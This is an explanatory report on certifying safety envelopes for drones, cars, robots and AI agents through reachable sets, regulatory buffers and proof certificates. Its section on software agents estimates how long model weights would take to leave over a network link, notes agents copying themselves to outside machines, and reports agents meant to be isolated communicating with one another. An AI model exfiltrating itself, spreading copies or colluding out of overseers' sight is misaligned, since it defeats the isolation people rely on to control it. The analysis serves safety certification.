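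The brake tests show how a routine software change can invalidate a model. After the eight tests, engineers doubled the pressure controller's gain, so that it reacted twice as strongly to an error in pressure, without changing any hardware. In the next test, the pressure built up faster and left the model's reachable set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. To cover the new recording, the program had to widen the range for how quickly the pressure follows a command by about a third and nearly triple the allowance for error in the measured torque.

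*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling* presents this as a strength of the method, since one new test was enough to update the model. That is fair for a development team, but the problem for an inspector is the time between the change and the test, when the old model was wrong and nothing in it showed the error. The paper suggests adding a margin based on engineering judgement until new recordings exist, and says no statistical guarantee applies in the meantime.

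This brake model included its controller, so, like a closed-loop envelope, it held only until the software changed.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this style of argument from drones to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches that each have three parts. A world model describes the AI system's surroundings and how its actions affect them, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the drone example, the equations of motion and their limits are the world model, "no drone over the crowd" is the specification, and the reachability program is the verifier.

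The guarantee can be absolute or a sound upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little, as an outer bound does.

The argument for this approach is that tests can't show that a capable AI system has no dangerous behaviour, just as they can't for drones, whereas a proof could. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued along these lines in 2023, and added that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. People could therefore let a powerful AI system they don't trust search for a safe program and a proof of its safety, and rely only on a small checking program they understand.

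Some proposals also use hardware to enforce such guarantees. One proposal for AI chips is a licence that covers a fixed number of operations. The chip counts its operations and stops at the limit unless it receives a new permission with a valid digital signature. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second would use up a licence for $10^{21}$ operations in about 11.6 days. The issuer could then cap the total computing done on a known set of chips, whatever programs they run.

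This scheme depends on the same assumptions as the drone bound. An update might reset a counter stored in firmware. Resetting one built into the silicon requires tampering with each chip, which is slower and easier to detect. The cap also covers only licensed chips, so the bound depends on knowing how many unlicensed chips exist.

Andrew Dickson set out the main objection in 2024, which is that a proof is about symbols, and somebody still has to show that the symbols match the world. He argued that for a system that acts on people, living cells or whole societies, nobody has an accurate enough model or could collect the data needed to set its starting state. He also argued that checking a proof from afar can't certify a machine, because the machine may have changed since the proof was made, so someone would have to keep inspecting it.

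The accidents above support much of this, since better mathematics wouldn't have prevented the mistakes involved. The Melbourne operator put the wrong wind into a reasonable formula, and in Orlando the fence was in the wrong place.

Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to describe everything. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the right amount of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. The drone bound supports this, because it requires only a few limits that an engineer can measure and then round up, with no model of the software, the crowd or the reason for the flight. Supporters can also answer the point about inspection by adding sensors that monitor each premise and a trusted fallback that takes over when a premise fails. The wind display in Melbourne could have served as such a monitor if it had been connected to an alarm and the drones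 had still had a safe way down.

These replies work well when the specification is about physical quantities with known limits, but they get weaker as it gets closer to what people care about. "No drone over the crowd" is provable, but a drone 50 metres away could still frighten the crowd into a dangerous rush. "No harm to the crowd" would forbid that, but proving it requires a model of how crowds behave, so Dickson's objection applies in full. Allowing for uncertainty doesn't make the proof possible, because a model that includes every way a crowd might react can't rule out a rush.

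### Trying the method on software agents

An AI agent that works through a computer also runs on hardware with limits, so an inspector could try the same calculation, starting with chip speed. A chip whose physical maximum is $10^{15}$ operations per second can perform at most $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations in an hour, whatever program it runs.

Converting a limit on operations into a limit on work requires an assumption about the program. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes, so the chip can produce at most 5,000 tokens a second. If the agent switches to a model with one billion parameters, the limit rises to 500,000. The bound on operations is like a hardware envelope, while the bound on tokens is like a closed-loop envelope.

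The network link gives a second bound. A link of 1 megabit per second carries at most 450 megabytes an hour in each direction. The larger model's parameters take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, so no software on the machine could send a full copy over that link in less than about 18.5 days. A copy compressed to half a byte per parameter would still take about 4.6 days. The bound assumes that the link is the only way out and that the equipment itself limits its speed. If the limit is a router setting, it is a firmware cap.

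Counting bits doesn't help with most other harms, because one short message may be enough to cause them. A 100-byte message could open a gate, place an order, or start a month-long program on a much larger computer. This link can carry 4.5 million such messages an hour, and making it a thousand times slower would still allow 4,500.

The drone calculation works because a drone with limited speed can only be near its starting point after a short time, so a small input has a small effect. But two messages that differ by one character can have completely different consequences, and the sender's hardware doesn't limit that difference, because the recipient's energy and machinery carry out the request.

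An analyst can fix this by including the recipient in the analysis, as described earlier for drones joined by a cable. If the agent is connected only to one example drone, that drone's envelope still holds. Starting from a hover in still air, the drone can't get more than 90 metres away in ten seconds, whatever message it receives. If the agent is connected to twenty drones, the product of their reachable sets covers everything the agent could make them do.

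But if the agent can reach the internet, the analysis has to include every machine that might respond and every person who might read a message and act on it, so the reachable set excludes almost nothing. The fourth premise also fails, because a program can start copies of itself on any machine that will run them, so the number of programs isn't fixed.

The bound therefore depends almost entirely on the fifth premise, that no outside machine or person adds to the agents' capabilities. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported that a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another. A diagram or settings page isn't enough evidence for an inspector to accept that a system is isolated. A computer with no network cable, no radio hardware and nobody carrying storage devices in or out is much closer to the drone case, and an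 inspector can check all three by looking. The people who read its screen still connect it to the outside, and the bound doesn't cover what they do next.

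## From a computed bound to a certified operating envelope

To approve a flight, the inspector needs a document that sets out where the drones may fly, under what conditions, and what happens if a condition fails. A reachable set supplies only part of this. Suppose an operator wants the example drone to photograph a roof near a crowd. Getting from the reachable set to a certificate takes six steps.

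1. Name the harm. "No drone over the crowd" is too narrow here, because a drone that loses power beside the crowd can still fall into it. The certificate should rule out a drone coming down on the crowd.
2. Fix the conditions of use, such as one drone of a named model, at most 100 metres up, flying level at no more than 10 metres per second, in wind of up to 5 metres per second.
3. Compute the bound under those conditions.
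4. Add margins for what the model leaves out, such as position error and delays.
5. Monitor the premises during the flight, using sensors that don't depend on the software under suspicion.
6. Specify the response when a premise fails, and check that the response would still work at that moment.

The sixth step affects the earlier ones. If the drone responds to rising wind by landing, and it descends at 2 metres per second, landing from 100 metres takes 50 seconds. The wind must stay within its limit throughout the descent, so the alarm must sound well before the wind reaches that limit. The choice of response also determines how far the drone must stay from the crowd.

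### A boundary buffer for the example drone

Suppose a supervisor brakes the drone when it crosses a line, and the crowd stands beyond that line. The buffer between the line and the crowd must cover how far past the line the drone could get. At 10 metres per second, the drone travels 5 metres during a half-second delay and another 10 metres while braking. Adding a position error of up to 1.5 metres gives a buffer of 16.5 metres in still air.

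Braking needs working motors and a flight controller that responds to commands. If an intruder controls both, the supervisor may only be able to cut the power. Ignoring air resistance, the drone then falls from 100 metres in about 4.5 seconds and travels about 45 metres forwards. With the same delay and position error, the buffer is about 52 metres.

| Response | Still air | Tailwind of 5 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
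| Brake to a hover | 16.5 m | 31.5 m |
| Cut the power at 100 m | 52 m | 77 m |

The tailwind raises the drone's ground speed to 15 metres per second, which more than doubles the braking distance. All four figures assume level flight. A climbing drone stays in the air longer after losing power but covers ground more slowly, and the worst combination of climb and ground speed adds only about a metre in still air. A dive could add much more, so the supervisor has to enforce the speed limit as well as the boundary.

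If the crowd is 60 metres from the drone's hover point and the roof is 30 metres away in the same direction, a drone that can brake reliably has room to do the job in still air. A drone that can only cut its power would have to stay within 8 metres of the hover point. Flying lower solves this, because a drone falling from 20 metres up travels only about 20 metres horizontally, and the buffer shrinks to 27 metres.

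NASA's Safeguard is an independent device for this purpose. It tracks the aircraft's position separately from the autopilot and can end the flight before the aircraft crosses a set boundary, so it can serve as the trusted supervisor of an enforced envelope. ASTM standard F3269 covers the general arrangement, called run time assurance, for aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully.

### Buffers in the European drone rules

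European regulators already use buffers of this kind. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for authorising drone flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need the full certification of a passenger aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out version 2.5. SORA divides the site into nested zones. The drone normally stays in the flight geography. The contingency volume surrounds the flight geography, and a drone that strays into it must be brought back or landed by the crew. These two zones form the operational volume. The ground risk buffer lies outside the operational volume, and a drone that has left that volume should come down within the buffer.

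EASA gives the example of a drone 1.5 metres across, also flying at 10 metres per second and 100 metres up. The width of its contingency volume is the same kind of sum as the braking buffer above.

| Component | Example drone | EASA's drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position and map errors | 1.5 m | 7 m |
| Delay | 5 m (0.5 s) | 10 m (1 s) |
| Braking | 10 m | 5.1 m |
| Total | 16.5 m | 22.1 m |

EASA's drone stops in half the distance because the formula lets it tilt to 45 degrees, which requires motors that can lift at least twice its weight. A sample form in the same document gives 34.5 metres for this width, but the formula gives 19.6 metres with the error values listed there, so an inspector should redo the arithmetic on any application.

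The simple rule is to make the ground risk buffer about as wide as the flight is high, here 113.9 metres. Multirotor operators may instead calculate the buffer from the aircraft's fall, which gives 48.8 metres. Even with the smaller buffer, people not involved in the flight should be at least 71 metres from the flight geography if the operator wants to treat the whole area as controlled ground.

Keeping the crowd outside the buffer matters because the method rates ground risk by the highest population density anywhere in the operational volume or buffer. For a drone up to a metre across, the ground risk class is 1 over controlled ground and 7 over a dense crowd. In airspace with almost no other aircraft, and without further mitigations, these classes require the least and the most demanding of six assurance levels, respectively.

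These buffers are smaller than a hardware envelope because the formulas use the highest speed the operator plans to fly, not the highest the motors allow. If 10 metres per second were only a firmware cap and the drone could fly at 18, the fall from the same height would need a buffer of about 87 metres. The formula for the fall also omits wind, which the formula for a parachute descent includes.

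SORA uses a different method for a drone that flies away altogether. It takes the average population density within the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at full speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres, because the method assumes that the flight's direction and duration are random. This is reasonable for a broken drone, but a hijacker could steer it straight at a crowd. SORA excludes security from its scope, although applicants must separately declare that they have measures against unlawful interference.

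Its target is also a rate, fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, whereas a reachable set either rules a harm out or doesn't.

### Whether a regulator would accept a reachable set as evidence

According to EASA slides, an operator may claim a more accurate ground risk buffer based on an analysis of failures, weather, delays and the drone's performance. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, asks applicants to explain how they calculated the buffer from the drone's flight characteristics and the containment requirements. A reachable-set calculation could form part of either submission. It is unclear from these texts whether an authority would accept the calculation on its own, and an authority would still want evidence for the speeds, delays and wind limits it uses.

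How closely the calculation is checked depends on the required level of assurance. Under SORA's general definitions, the operator declares compliance at the low level, supplies evidence at the medium level, and has the authority or a body it designates verify the claim at the high level. For a drone up to a metre across with one of the two lowest assurance levels, EASA asks only for low-level containment even if a crowd of nearly 40,000 is within a kilometre, provided the surrounding area isn't too densely populated on average. The British version, UK CAA's *COR*, lists four containment criteria, and the one about keeping the drone inside the ground risk buffer doesn't apply at the low level. A proof could therefore provide stronger evidence than the rules require in some of the cases that most concern the inspector.

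EASA (2025) adopted SORA 2.5 in September 2025 and left version 2.0 in force alongside it. Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules* reports that EASA's consolidated rules of June 2026 include the new version. According to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025), Norway accepted new applications under version 2.0 until the end of March 2026 and issues authorisations for two years, so authorisations under the old version can remain valid for some time.

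### One operator with many drones

SORA allows one operator to fly several drones at once but gives less guidance on the group as a whole. On the application form, the operator states how many drones each pilot may control, for example one pilot for five drones or a pool of three pilots for ten. That number can't exceed the limit in the drone's flight manual.

For light shows and similar displays, EASA recommends that operators look for common-mode failures, meaning single faults that affect many drones at once, and adapt the method in consultation with the authority. It leaves the risk of collision between two drones to a future revision and until then expects operators to have their own way of keeping drones apart.

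If each drone's hours count separately, a ten-minute show with 500 drones is about 83 flight hours. SORA's limit of one death per million hours would then allow about eight deaths per 100,000 shows. A good record for single drones is weak evidence that a show meets this limit, because the record may not include any faults that would bring down hundreds of drones together, as happened in Melbourne when the wind speed exceeded the limit.

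### Safe distances between cars

Road vehicles can't reserve a separate area each, so their safety rules have to make assumptions about other drivers. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, turns such assumptions into minimum distances. For two cars in the same lane, the rear car must keep a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{front}}},$$

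or no gap at all if this is negative. The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The front car may brake at up to $b_{\text{front}}$. The rear car may speed up at $a$ during its reaction time $\rho$, and then brakes at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or harder.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the rear car reacts within half a second, accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared and then brakes at 4. If the front car can brake at up to 8, the gap must be at least 40.4 metres. If it can actually brake at 10, the figure Orzechowski and colleagues used for the limit of tyre grip, the gap must be at least 45.4 metres, so the original gap would be 5 metres too short.

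The choice of $b_{\text{front}}$ is therefore a safety decision. IEEE 2846 specifies a minimum set of reasonably foreseeable assumptions about other road users' motion that an automated car's safety model has to cover. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi et al., 2026) points out that the standard doesn't specify how the automated car should behave or how to test for conformity, and doesn't guarantee that two conforming cars are safe together. "Reasonably foreseeable" also covers less than "physically possible", so a car that satisfies the standard may still be unprepared for what another car's hardware can do.

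### Proofs that a small program can check

Even if the assumptions are right, the inspector has to trust the program that computed the reachable set. Reachability tools round their numbers at every step, and their code is usually too complicated to prove correct. A proof certificate avoids this problem. The tool supplies evidence along with its answer, and a small trusted program checks that evidence, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed for AI.

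*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) certifies a computed operating envelope with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and physical motion. A numerical tool first finds a set of states and a range of allowed commands for each state. The prover then has to show that every allowed command keeps the machine safe during one control period, say 0.1 seconds, and that the machine ends the period back in the set, where another allowed command exists. If both hold, the machine stays safe for any number of periods.

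The slow part is proving that one zonotope lies inside another. General methods for such arithmetic take too long for sets with ten or twenty generators, so the prover checks a witness instead. Let the inner zonotope have centre $c$ and its generators as the columns of a matrix $G$, and let the outer one have centre $b$ and generators $H$. The inner zonotope lies inside the outer one if there are a matrix $\Gamma$ and a vector $\beta$ with

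$$H\Gamma = G, \qquad b-c = H\beta, \qquad \lVert(\Gamma,\beta)\rVert_\infty \le 1.$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ gives the coefficients that express each inner generator as a linear combination of the outer ones. The last condition means that no outer generator contributes more than its full length.

For example, let the inner set be a box with generators $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let the outer set have the same centre and generators $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The first inner generator is half of $(2,0)$. The second is $(1,1)$ minus half of $(2,0)$. Ignoring signs, the recipe uses two halves of $(2,0)$ and one whole $(1,1)$, which is exactly the full length of each outer generator, so the box fits. Finding a recipe takes an optimisation program, but checking it takes only a few multiplications and additions, and the check fails if the program makes a mistake.

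The solver's answer usually contains small rounding errors, so $H\Gamma$ may not equal $G$ exactly. Hellwig and colleagues accept a small mismatch if the recipe leaves enough of the outer generators unused to cover it. In the example, enlarging the outer set by 1% would allow a mismatch of about 0.01, far more than ordinary rounding produces.

With the certificate, the inspector no longer has to trust the reachability program or the optimisation program, or assume that their rounding errors are harmless. The inspector still has to trust the theorem prover, the arithmetic procedure it relies on, the model of the machine, and the code that keeps the real commands within the allowed range.

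The method is at an early stage. Hellwig and colleagues demonstrate it on a one-kilogram mass moving along a line and on a jet-engine model with two state variables. For the mass, they checked by eye that one set lay inside the other and say that a formal proof could follow. They computed the set for a disturbance that can shift the mass by a centimetre in one control period, but the motion bounds they give for the prover allow an error of only about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, so a proof from those bounds would cover the mass only when nothing disturbs it.

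### Why separate certificates do not add up

Certificates combine easily if each agent stays in its own reserved region, as the braking drones described earlier do. They are harder to combine when agents share space and each one's safety depends on how the others behave. For example, certificates that agent A is safe beside B and that C is safe beside B don't establish whether A is safe beside C.

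Li and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane. Each developer places one point, and the group is safe if no two points are more than a distance $\delta$ apart. A regulator publishes one reference point for everyone to test against. If $\delta$ is 10 metres, one developer can place a point 8 metres east of the reference and another 7 metres west. Both pass, but their points are 15 metres apart.

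To fix this, Li and colleagues define a stricter property. They call a set of designs compatible if any number of agents with those designs, in any arrangement, avoid every unacceptable outcome. Given a compatible reference set $F_0$, which they call the seed, a design $\pi$ is future-proof if

$$F \cup \{\pi\} \ \text{is compatible for every compatible set } F \supseteq F_0.$$

A future-proof design therefore works with anything that could join the reference set without causing trouble. If every developer's design is future-proof, all the designs work together, even if nobody has tested them against one another.

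With one reference point, only the reference point itself is future-proof, because every other position is too far from some permitted point on the opposite side. Adding reference points permits fewer designs but makes more of them future-proof. With two reference points 10 metres apart, the midpoint is future-proof, because every position within 10 metres of both is within about 8.7 metres of the midpoint. With three at the corners of a triangle with 10-metre sides, every position that passes the simple test is future-proof.

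### Braking cars and warehouse robots

The same thing happens with cars following one another in a lane at the same speed and spacing. Suppose they travel at 20 metres per second with gaps of 20 metres, and the regulator's reference car brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay.

| Car | Braking rate | Delay | Total stopping distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 43.3 m |
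| A | 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 35 m |
| B | 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 50 m |

If A brakes hard in front of the reference car, the reference car stops 1.7 metres behind it. If the reference car brakes hard in front of B, B stops with 3.3 metres to spare. Both designs are also safe in the opposite order and behind copies of themselves, so both pass. But if A brakes hard in front of B, A stops in 25 metres. With the 20-metre gap, B has 45 metres to stop in and needs 50, so it hits A.

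Li and colleagues derive an exact test for whether a car in this model is future-proof. The car must brake no harder than the hardest-braking car in the reference set. It must also stop within the longest stopping distance in that set, unless it can safely follow even the hardest-braking car that could exist. With this one reference car, A fails the first condition and B fails the second. A's better brakes are a problem because the car behind has to stop too. The regulator could add either A or B to the reference set, which would make that car future-proof and exclude the other.

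The second case simulates warehouse robots that differ only in which of eight nearby squares make them give way. Of the 256 possible designs, 38 work with copies of themselves. Eighteen of these yield to the left, 16 to the right, and 4 to both sides. Any robot that yields left can end up colliding with any robot that yields right, and even designs that yield to the same side are often incompatible. The largest compatible set has only five designs.

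Which designs are future-proof also depends on the choice of reference robots. With one of those five as the only reference, only that design is future-proof. Adding a particular second design as a reference makes only those two future-proof, while adding a different second design instead makes all five future-proof.

A test also has to record enough detail. If it reports only whether the robots collided or ran out of time, every design that works with the reference robots gets the same result, whether or not it is future-proof. A sound test would then have to reject every design, unless the reference set leaves only one possible convention. Li and colleagues suggest recording the robots' full paths, though for the cars, measuring the smallest gap is enough.

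Choosing a good reference set is an open problem. Li and colleagues give an exact formula for the cars, which differ in only two numbers, but computing which designs are future-proof is generally intractable. The warehouse results come from simulations on three maps and partly depend on chance, so they show how rare compatibility can be but do not certify any design.

### Recertification after a software update

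Li and colleagues note that one over-the-air update can alter two million vehicles overnight. A controller update requires a new analysis of a closed-loop envelope, but not necessarily of a hardware or enforced one. The certificate should therefore list the exact software versions it covers and the parts that may change without new approval.

Future-proof testing would make updates easier to approve. The manufacturer would test only the new version against the reference set, and other manufacturers wouldn't have to repeat their tests. Without it, an update to one fleet could cast doubt on every certificate that depends on that fleet's behaviour.

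An update also has to be safe while it is being rolled out. Suppose a warehouse switches its robots from a design that yields left to one that yields right. Each version may work on its own, but robots running different versions can collide when they share the floor partway through the update. The operator has to show that the two versions are compatible, or stop every robot until the update is complete.

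A machine approved as future-proof can also lose that status without being changed. Suppose the reference car brakes at 8 metres per second squared after half a second, and no car on the market brakes harder than 10. At the same speed and spacing as before, a car that stops in 39.3 metres is future-proof, because it has 40 metres to stop in even behind the hardest-braking car. If a manufacturer then builds a car that brakes at 12, the reference car can follow it safely, but the approved car would hit it. The new car would fail the existing test because it brakes harder than the reference car, so the danger arises only if the regulator later adds it to the reference set. Li and colleagues conclude that new kinds of design can only reduce the number of existing designs that are future-proof, unless the regulator also enlarges the reference set.

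Under EASA's guidance, an operator needs prior approval to change the serial numbers on an authorisation only at the two highest of the six assurance levels. At the other four, an inspector who relies on measured motor limits would have to restrict the certificate to the drones that were measured, or require a new test for each replacement.
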